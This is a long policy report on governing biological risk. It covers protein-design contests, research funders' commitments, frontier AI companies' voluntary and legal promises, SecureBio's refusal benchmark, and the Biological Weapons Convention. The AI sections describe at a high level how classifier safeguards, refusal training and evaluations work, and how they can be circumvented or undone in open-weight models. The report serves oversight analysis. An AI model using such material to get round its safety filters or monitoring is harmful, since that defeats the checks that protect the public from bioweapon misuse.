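The main safeguard in both design contests was the choice of target. Entrants could win only by improving a useful laboratory enzyme or by binding a well-known drug target, so the contests gave them no reason to design anything hazardous. A long safety form would have been excessive for such a narrow task. But the choice of target would not deter an entrant who didn't care about winning, and neither organiser described any check on the sequences. Liberum relied on the entrants' word. Its rules do not mention the protein designers' pledge, though Liberum may well have written them before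 the pledge came out.

Adaptyv's ordinary customer contract, the *Foundry Terms & Conditions*, gives it more protection. The company can cancel an experiment for reasons that include biosecurity and biosafety, but the contract does not set out how it would identify a problem. It is unclear whether the contract applies to contest entrants. Customers normally get a refund after a cancellation, including one on biosecurity grounds, unless Adaptyv cancelled because they had infringed intellectual property or breached confidentiality.

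Contests also change who can check the designer, because the DNA supplier's customer is the organiser. Twist Bioscience, whose page on *Crowdsourced Protein Design* lists genes among the products used, could screen the sequences it made for the contest but had no direct dealings with the hundreds of people who might have designed them. Only the organiser can ask about the designers. A sensible minimum would be for organisers of future contests to verify the identity of anyone whose design they intend to make, and to tell entrants that they will screen every sequence and reject any that raise concern.

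### Limits of a contest's authority

Organisers lose most of their authority when the event ends. iGEM's *Safety and Security Hub* (2019) told teams to think about the risks if their project became a product, but iGEM would have no say over a company the students later founded. Later penalties also cannot withdraw work that has already been published, such as Liberum's entries, which are in the public domain.

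Contests are also voluntary, and someone with a harmful purpose is unlikely to submit the work to judges and then post it online. Contest rules are better suited to preventing accidents and naive mistakes. They could help with the newcomers in GovAI's "gray zone", but only those who enter a contest.

Scoring can work against caution. Liberum gave seven points out of ten for the enzyme's activity and three for the write-up, including one for giving enough detail for others to repeat the work. Teams earned no points for considering how their method might be misused. iGEM, by contrast, requires teams to show that their project is "responsible and good for the world" to win a silver medal, and it awards a separate prize for safety and security. Students may write what they think judges want to read, but they at least have to consider whether their project is responsible.

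A more speculative worry is that organisers might hesitate to adopt rules their sponsors dislike. iGEM's teams get synthetic DNA through partnerships with suppliers such as Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, and *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* mentions a commercial partner that helped screen projects for hazards. Both suppliers publicly support mandatory DNA screening, however, so their influence probably favours caution. Adaptyv's position is more awkward, because it sells protein testing and a popular contest advertises that service. Strict checks could reduce entries, although there is no sign that Adaptyv kept its rules light for that reason.

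Defenders reply that contests reach scientists early, before careless habits form. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* credits iGEM with teaching thousands of young scientists about security, but nobody seems to have followed former participants into their careers to find out how many still act on what they learned.

The 49 recent iGEM participants in the risk-assessment study provide a little indirect evidence about the competition's safety programme. On a five-point scale, they rated their familiarity with dual-use research of concern at 2.3 on average, compared with 4.3 for the experts. About 29% thought synthetic biologists were generally too cautious, a view none of the experts shared. These results are disappointing for people who had just been through the programme. However, the students rated the four projects as somewhat riskier than the experts did, so they were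 hardly complacent, and some may have learned to consider such risks without learning the American policy term for them. The study cannot show whether the programme made a difference, because the participants were volunteers and there was no comparison group of students from outside iGEM.

There is better evidence that contests can test rules with little disruption. iGEM's first definition of a gene drive produced six false alarms in two years, which led only to some extra paperwork and a few meetings. While writing their case study, Millett and colleagues also noticed that readers could take a list of examples in the revised definition as complete, and they corrected that too. A national regulator that made the same mistakes could have held up research for years. Some of the staff also took the experience into later work. Alexanian, for example, worked with Microsoft's researchers on strengthening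 DNA screening against AI-designed sequences.

### Funders and the Bio Funders Compact

A research funder has the same kind of authority over grant recipients as a contest organiser has over entrants, usually for several years and over work that pays people's salaries. Federal grant conditions, such as those on DNA purchases, do not apply to research that foundations, charities or investors pay for.

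NTI and CEPI launched the Bio Funders Compact in June 2024 (CEPI, *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*, 2024). Funders that sign it make five commitments (NTI, *Bio Funders Compact*). They promise to review proposals for biosecurity and biosafety before funding them, check afterwards whether researchers follow good practice, write a plan for doing this, put a named person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders.

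The Compact then lists optional measures. Funders could inspect laboratories, or write clauses into their grants that require researchers to report accidents and risky changes of plan. They could also reserve the right to suspend or end funding after a major violation. A funder that signs the Compact and then ignores it faces no penalty, because the Compact does not provide for audits, complaints or the removal of signatories. NTI intends signatories to report their progress at a regular forum, which would put some peer pressure on them.

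Few funders have joined the compact. The founding signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, and NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* still listed only those three in August 2026. Sentinel Bio exists to fund biosecurity, and CEPI already had its own biosecurity strategy, so these funders needed the least persuading. NTI says most funders do not conduct rigorous biosecurity reviews, and signatures from those funders would change practice the most.

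Larger organisations have shown interest without signing. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Kavli Foundation and Open Philanthropy attended the first forum in October 2024, where participants discussed putting DNA screening requirements into grant agreements, according to NTI (2024). Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has paid for NTI's work on guidance for funders. After a second forum in May 2025, NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) described "a growing coalition of funders", but the number of signatories had not grown.

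NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* gives funders a practical method for reviewing proposals. Funders first run a quick screen for proposals that involve pathogens with epidemic potential, changes that could make a biological agent more harmful, or agents with unknown risks. These proposals then get a detailed assessment and should go ahead only if the applicants can show, among other things, that no safer research would achieve the same public health benefit. Finally, the funder and the researchers agree on precautions.

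However, the guidance excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, for which NTI promises a separate framework. It also has no method yet for research done entirely on computers, and refers funders to any other guidelines they have. A foundation that received a proposal to train a powerful biological AI model would get almost no help from the guidance.

CEPI (2026) has written its own procedure for proposals to develop AI tools, including biological models, chatbots and agents. The procedure centers on a form in which applicants score how much the tool could help a skilled person cause harm, how far it lowers the barrier for someone without training, and how independently it operates. They then weigh the benefits against the risks, describe their safeguards and rate the remaining risk.

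Applicants have a reason to score themselves leniently, but CEPI's biosecurity and scientific staff review their answers. The staff can ask for more information, require extra oversight or reject the proposal. CEPI can also require an outside evaluation or managed access, and may pay for the precautions. The form sets no score at which staff must refuse a proposal, so the decision depends largely on their judgement. iGEM's experience suggests that experts will often disagree.

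CEPI asks applicants who plan to make a tool fully open-source to justify that choice. This reverses the default in the protein designers' pledge, which favours open release. A developer who has barely looked for risks will struggle to justify full open release convincingly. CEPI asks for the justification before anyone has trained the model or published its weights.

CEPI can impose these conditions only on those who seek its funding. An applicant it turns down can approach a less strict funder. The Compact suggests that funders share records of research they have declined to support, but this is optional, and the Compact has only three signatories so far.

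## Frontier AI companies' promises on biological risk

The companies that build frontier AI models do not depend on research grants, so a funder such as CEPI has little influence over them. Since 2023 they have instead made promises to governments, one another and the public. Most of these promises mention biology, and some are becoming law, but the companies still write most of the rules they follow.

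### What the companies have promised

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to have people inside and outside each company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. These testers would look for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

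Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, while the September text covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best. The July text therefore did not apply to a company whose new model only matched the frontier. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

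At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Under the commitments, each company decides which severe risks to cover, so biological risk is addressed in the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lists biological and chemical threats among its high-risk areas, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

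Six of the largest developers also work together in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists ways to stop people using a model to make a biological weapon. Every member's framework includes training the model to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring users' requests and the model's answers, but only some include removing hazardous material from the training data. The Forum found that the frameworks did not specify which techniques suit biology, and it did not recommend a combination itself, so the taxonomy is a list of options rather than a working protocol like the IGSC's.

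The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The controls must monitor models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a committee of the company's board oversees both. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

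The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met officials. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
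- It "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same January date, in the White House's words as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Biology's place in the timetable is also a little odd, because the White House sentence quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) names biosecurity as a critical area to monitor, but gives the purpose as keeping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. That purpose doesn't cover a model that explains virology to someone who might misuse it.

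| Promise | Who made it | What it covers on biology | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies by July 2024 | Red-teaming for biological and other weapons risks | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at launch | Whatever each company counts as a severe risk | Readers can inspect the published frameworks |
| Companies' own frameworks (since 2023) | Each company separately | Thresholds for help with biological weapons | Varies by company |
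| Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy (2025) | Industry association with six members by 2024 | A catalogue of possible safeguards | None |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | Monitoring of models in areas that include biosecurity | An auditor whom each company hires |

### How a threshold rule works

The frameworks contain the most specific promises, usually as threshold rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes such a rule as an if-then commitment, under which the company must add stricter safeguards if a model can do certain dangerous things in biology. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 shows how this works in practice.

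Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. The second covers new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model crosses this threshold if it could take the specialist's place.

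Anthropic's staff test each model to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. In typical tests, the model tries to find the fault in a laboratory protocol or answers questions about pathogens. But the policy sets no pass mark and does not specify which tests count, because Anthropic considers the science too young to fix either in advance. Instead, the company publishes Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk.

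Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that crosses the known-weapons threshold. Separate AI models called classifiers check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions after vetting. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights against theft, since a thief could run the model without classifiers. For the new-weapons threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

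Anthropic thinks the new-weapons threshold calls for more than this, and recommends that developers have safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, and security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND. It does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it has kept some unconditional promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these include ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds.

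Anthropic also decides who applies the rule and who may change it. Under the 2025 versions, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). No government agency or other company has to agree to a change. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year, and one of those five revised the new-weapons threshold. It publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so the public can see what changed, but only after the change has been made.

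### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Threshold rules assume that a company can tell when a model has crossed a threshold, which became difficult in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger through testing, so it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* records that the threshold then covered help for people with basic technical training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

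OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Help Net Security reports that the company reasoned the same way about computer attacks in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level.

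These decisions are the best evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do. Filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate scientists, and no American law required them. Both companies could have waited for proof, which might have come only after someone misused a model.

Even so, each company could rewrite the rule it was applying. Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard when it released Claude Opus 4. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it made the standard easier to meet by covering fewer kinds of attackers. The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been sensible, since such people are very hard to stop.

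By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards, and it had paused some training, so the revision was not clearly a retreat. A binding rule would at least have stayed in force while people debated its replacement.

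### Have the companies kept their promises?

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 items and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

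The companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The indicator most relevant to biology is whether a company's red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. The other 14 companies may still have tested for biological risks, since a company failed if it left out any risk on the list. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where 11 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores they describe.

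A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some promises also made little sense for companies that hardly develop their own models. A high score doesn't show that a promise changed a company's behavior, since the company may have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring system. They suggest that six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done to keep it.

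A company can publish a test result without giving readers enough information to interpret it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the spring 2025 reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each chemical or biological test against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to understand a result. It includes how many questions a test contained, how human experts performed and what score would have ruled a danger in or out.

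OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. If each company had copied the best practice in the other reports, it could have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. No report met the remaining seven. The three reports came out before STREAM, so these omissions didn't break a promise. Reed and colleagues chose these companies because their reports were among the most detailed available.

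Some of the gaps could mislead a reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easy format with one correct answer to pick. SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

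None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion about its model. This is a serious omission for a threshold rule, because readers who do not know what result would have triggered stronger safeguards cannot tell whether the company applied its rule.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Outsiders can test refusals without a company's help by asking a model dangerous questions and seeing whether it answers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the largest such comparison in biology, covering 52 models from ten major developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts of three kinds:

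| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk information | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use research knowledge | 149 | Refuse the general public, but answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including topics close to the line | 144 | Always answer |

The most cautious model refused almost all of the 398 prompts in the first two groups, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. The models that refused most often were a few highly capable ones with closed (unpublished) weights. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Models could be cautious and still be useful to biologists. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless question, and even the lowest-scoring model answered 75% of them. Cautious models' mistakes were mostly on questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

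Refusal rates also changed while SecureBio was finishing its study. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became almost 30% more likely to refuse dangerous prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became less likely to, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A company can therefore weaken a safeguard without releasing a new model, and a report published on launch day will not show the change. The study did not test deliberate attempts to get around refusals, so even a model with a near-perfect score may be less safe than it looks.

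SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. If a leading company's model crosses a biological threshold in January, an open-weight model with the same abilities could appear in May. Even if nobody can defeat the company's filters, someone who wants to cause harm could then use the open model instead if it lacks comparable safeguards. Training the open model to refuse would not help much, because users could undo the training. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members' safeguards may become obsolete if other developers build equally capable models without any.

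A DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders leaves a similar gap, but it can start screening later, whereas a developer cannot withdraw model weights once they are published. All six signatories of the Accord are American, so it leaves out developers elsewhere.

A four-month lead can still be useful because vaccine researchers can use the better model first, and DNA suppliers can update their screening before dangerous abilities spread, as suppliers did before the Microsoft study came out. The leaders of several AI companies have asked Congress to make that screening mandatory. But a lead helps only if somebody uses the time, and none of the companies' promises requires anyone outside the companies to do so.

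### How three states turned promises into duties

California was the first state to base a law on the companies' frameworks. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

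SB 53 changes the legal force of a company's promises by requiring the company to follow the framework it publishes. Before the law, a company that skipped a test it had promised to run risked mainly embarrassment. It can now be fined if the promise is in the framework it published under the law. Such lapses can be small. For example, Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

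SB 53 requires developers to explain how they set risk thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds. A developer with a lax biological threshold complies as long as it publishes the threshold and sticks to it. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of being fined for breaking a published commitment also gives developers a reason to promise less.

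Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal ones. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, and that the company addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore not be legally binding, although SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

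New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by then, but the Illinois law will prevent the companies it covers from dropping their auditors if political support for audits weakens.

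California's computing threshold also leaves out specialist tools, since it is a hundred times the highest figure in Epoch AI's survey of biology models. Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* describes a presidential order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a law to replace the three state laws.

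### Flexibility and self-grading

The companies' best argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which tests reliably reveal a dangerous model. The virology test showed no difference between o1 and o3 in one format but a clear difference in another. If the law had required the first, easier format, companies would have had to keep running a test that no longer measured progress. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use the same approach in several countries. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a start at its launch, and its text accepts that putting the steps into law may later make sense.

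Critics reply that the companies assess themselves. Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, objects that the Accord leaves companies largely free to decide which safeguards to adopt and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi proposes agreeing in advance on observable warning signs and pairing each with an action. One sign would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Independent evaluators would have to look for such evidence by testing models before release.

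In 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had misused its models in biology and said it had banned the accounts. The disclosure suggests that the company's monitoring catches some misuse, but outsiders know about the cases because Anthropic chose to publish them. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm or a model that evades its developer's control, so it probably does not cover an attempt that the company stopped.

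Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no way to enforce it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions made in a race. The Accord provides for outside auditors, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an undemanding evaluator.

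SecureBio's rules show what a demanding evaluator might ask for. It requests access to models without their safety filters, to measure what they could do if someone bypassed the safeguards, and it reports when its access was inadequate. It keeps some test questions secret and accepts no payment that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have unfavourable findings removed. It has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These arrangements address much of the complaint about companies evaluating their own models, but SecureBio still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and cannot stop a release because of its findings.

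The uncertainty about tests is a good reason to keep them out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to let developers decide whether their own models have passed. Anthropic largely agrees, and concludes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough.

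## The Tianjin Guidelines, the WHO framework and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has nearly 190 member states, so it applies in almost every country where an AI company or a DNA supplier might operate. But it binds only governments and leaves each to decide what rules to make for scientists and companies. Its members have argued since the 1990s about how to check that governments comply. Universities, science academies and the World Health Organization (WHO) have written voluntary guidance for people the treaty does not bind directly.

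### What the treaty requires of governments

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty contains no list of banned organisms, and whether an agent is lawful depends on its purpose. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from BWC meetings for CBW Events, notes that the ban therefore covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. The ban also covers a virus designed with AI if a state makes it as a weapon.

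The Biological Weapons Convention applies to scientists and companies through Article IV, which requires each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory. The treaty does not require governments to mandate DNA screening or to test biological AI models. A developer who carelessly releases a dangerous model does not break the treaty, though national law may forbid the release.

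The BWC has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In the 1990s members began negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States but could not because the negotiating group worked by consensus, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). Members still exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their laboratories and other relevant activities, but nobody verifies them.

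### Why agreement takes so long

Members review the treaty at a conference about every five years. The 2022 Review Conference set up a working group to try again to strengthen the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the mandate, which gave the group 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 to recommend measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group had to decide by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto. It was meant to finish preferably before the end of 2025, but it missed that date.

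By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, and had five working days left, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). All the agreement is provisional, so a state that blocks the last few paragraphs can still prevent the rest from being adopted. Those paragraphs include some of the oldest disputes, such as when a country may refuse to export biological materials. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

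Even if the group reached a deal, it would take effect slowly. The group only makes recommendations, which the next Review Conference, in 2027, would have to adopt. The group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, wants that conference to put some measures into effect immediately, because anything it only starts might have to wait for the following conference in 2032. By contrast, Anthropic revised its safety policy several times in 2026.

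The annual Meeting of States Parties has done even less. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the latest meeting opened and closed on 15 December 2025 without discussing anything substantive. Russia objected to the rules on how observers take part, as it had in the previous two years. Côte d'Ivoire complained that procedure was getting in the way of important issues, and South Africa, speaking for the African members, said the lack of discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. The next meeting is due to begin on 14 December 2026.

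### How a Chinese proposal became the Tianjin Guidelines

Codes of conduct gained support in the BWC after the protocol failed. In November 2001 President George W. Bush proposed a universal code of ethics for life scientists as one of his alternatives to the protocol. The 2006 Review Conference recognised the importance of codes and asked members to encourage them. China and Pakistan submitted a working paper on a model code in 2016, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021).

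A code written by two governments was unlikely to win support from scientists in other countries, and in 2021 three non-governmental bodies rewrote it: Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. The IAP's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* reports that they worked closely with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. Scientists from four continents advised on the text at two online workshops, and the IAP endorsed it that July.

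The Guidelines contain ten principles:

| Principle | What it asks, in brief |
|---|---|
| Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse |
| Laws and norms | Know and follow the relevant laws, including the ban on biological weapons |
| Responsible conduct of research | Act with integrity and take steps to prevent misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment |
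| Respect for research participants | Protect the people and animals involved in research |
| Research process management | Weigh benefits against risks at every stage of a project |
| Education and training | Keep scientists at all levels trained in their responsibilities |
| Dissemination of findings | Balance the benefits of publishing against the risk of misuse |
| Public engagement | Help the public understand both the benefits and the risks |
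| Role of institutions | Have institutes, funders and publishers watch for misuse and reduce the risk of it |
| International cooperation | Work and learn together across borders |

Almost any scientist could agree to these principles, but few of them would settle a hard case. They do not specify which experiments need review, how long a DNA order must be before a supplier screens it, or which office should receive a report. This is partly deliberate, since the Guidelines are meant to help universities and national academies write their own codes. The Guidelines set no penalties, and nobody checks whether institutions follow them.

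### What the treaty's members did with them

China and Pakistan asked the 2022 Review Conference to endorse the Guidelines and to have members report to the 2027 conference on how they had spread the Guidelines. Brazil joined as a sponsor, and the United States also argued for endorsement. The conference ended without endorsing them, and members failed to agree on the usual article-by-article review of the treaty, which would have been the natural place for an endorsement.

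The working group's draft language on the Guidelines has since weakened. In the October 2025 draft, states would "welcome" them as one useful model for voluntary use. That December the United States reversed its position and refused to accept a paragraph that endorsed the Guidelines without mentioning any others, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). By August 2026 the draft used "acknowledge" instead. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States then proposed deleting the sentence, while Iran wanted states only to "take note". China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

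No delegation seems to have objected to any of the ten principles. The dispute is over how much credit the members should give to a text named after a Chinese city, and the United States changed its position when its administration changed. The same political disputes can therefore stall both voluntary and binding texts once supporters of a voluntary text ask a treaty body to approve it.

Endorsement would have mattered less if research institutions had adopted the Guidelines on their own, but there is little public evidence that they have. No register lists universities or institutes that have rewritten their codes to match. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), which helped write the Guidelines, was still urging members in a statement to the 2022 conference to find ways to educate research institutions about them. The reports that China and Pakistan proposed might have provided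 some evidence, but they depended on the endorsement. Even where institutions use such material, its effect is uncertain. According to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Education in Support*, it is not always clear whether efforts to raise scientists' awareness have worked.

### The WHO framework

In September 2022 WHO published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. It is much longer than the Tianjin Guidelines and is meant for a wider audience of governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and scientists. It sets out shared values, describes tools for managing biological risks (such as legislation, training and codes of conduct), and includes checklists and case studies. A health ministry with no biosecurity policy could use it to work out which body should be responsible for what, but WHO cannot require any member to do so.

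The framework, which appeared before ChatGPT, treats AI as one of several technologies converging with biology. It gives model developers no specific tests to run and no rule for deciding when to withhold a model's weights. WHO's updated laboratory biosecurity guidance of 2024 added advice on cybersecurity and new technologies, including AI, but it is written for people who run laboratories.

Other groups have begun extending WHO's terms to AI. INHR, a non-governmental organisation with offices in the United States and Geneva, used the framework's definitions of biosafety and biosecurity in its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), but widened them so that biosecurity also covers protecting sensitive biological data and model weights from theft or misuse.

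### AI enters the negotiations

President Trump raised AI's profile in the BWC in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening instead of analysing the proposal's details.

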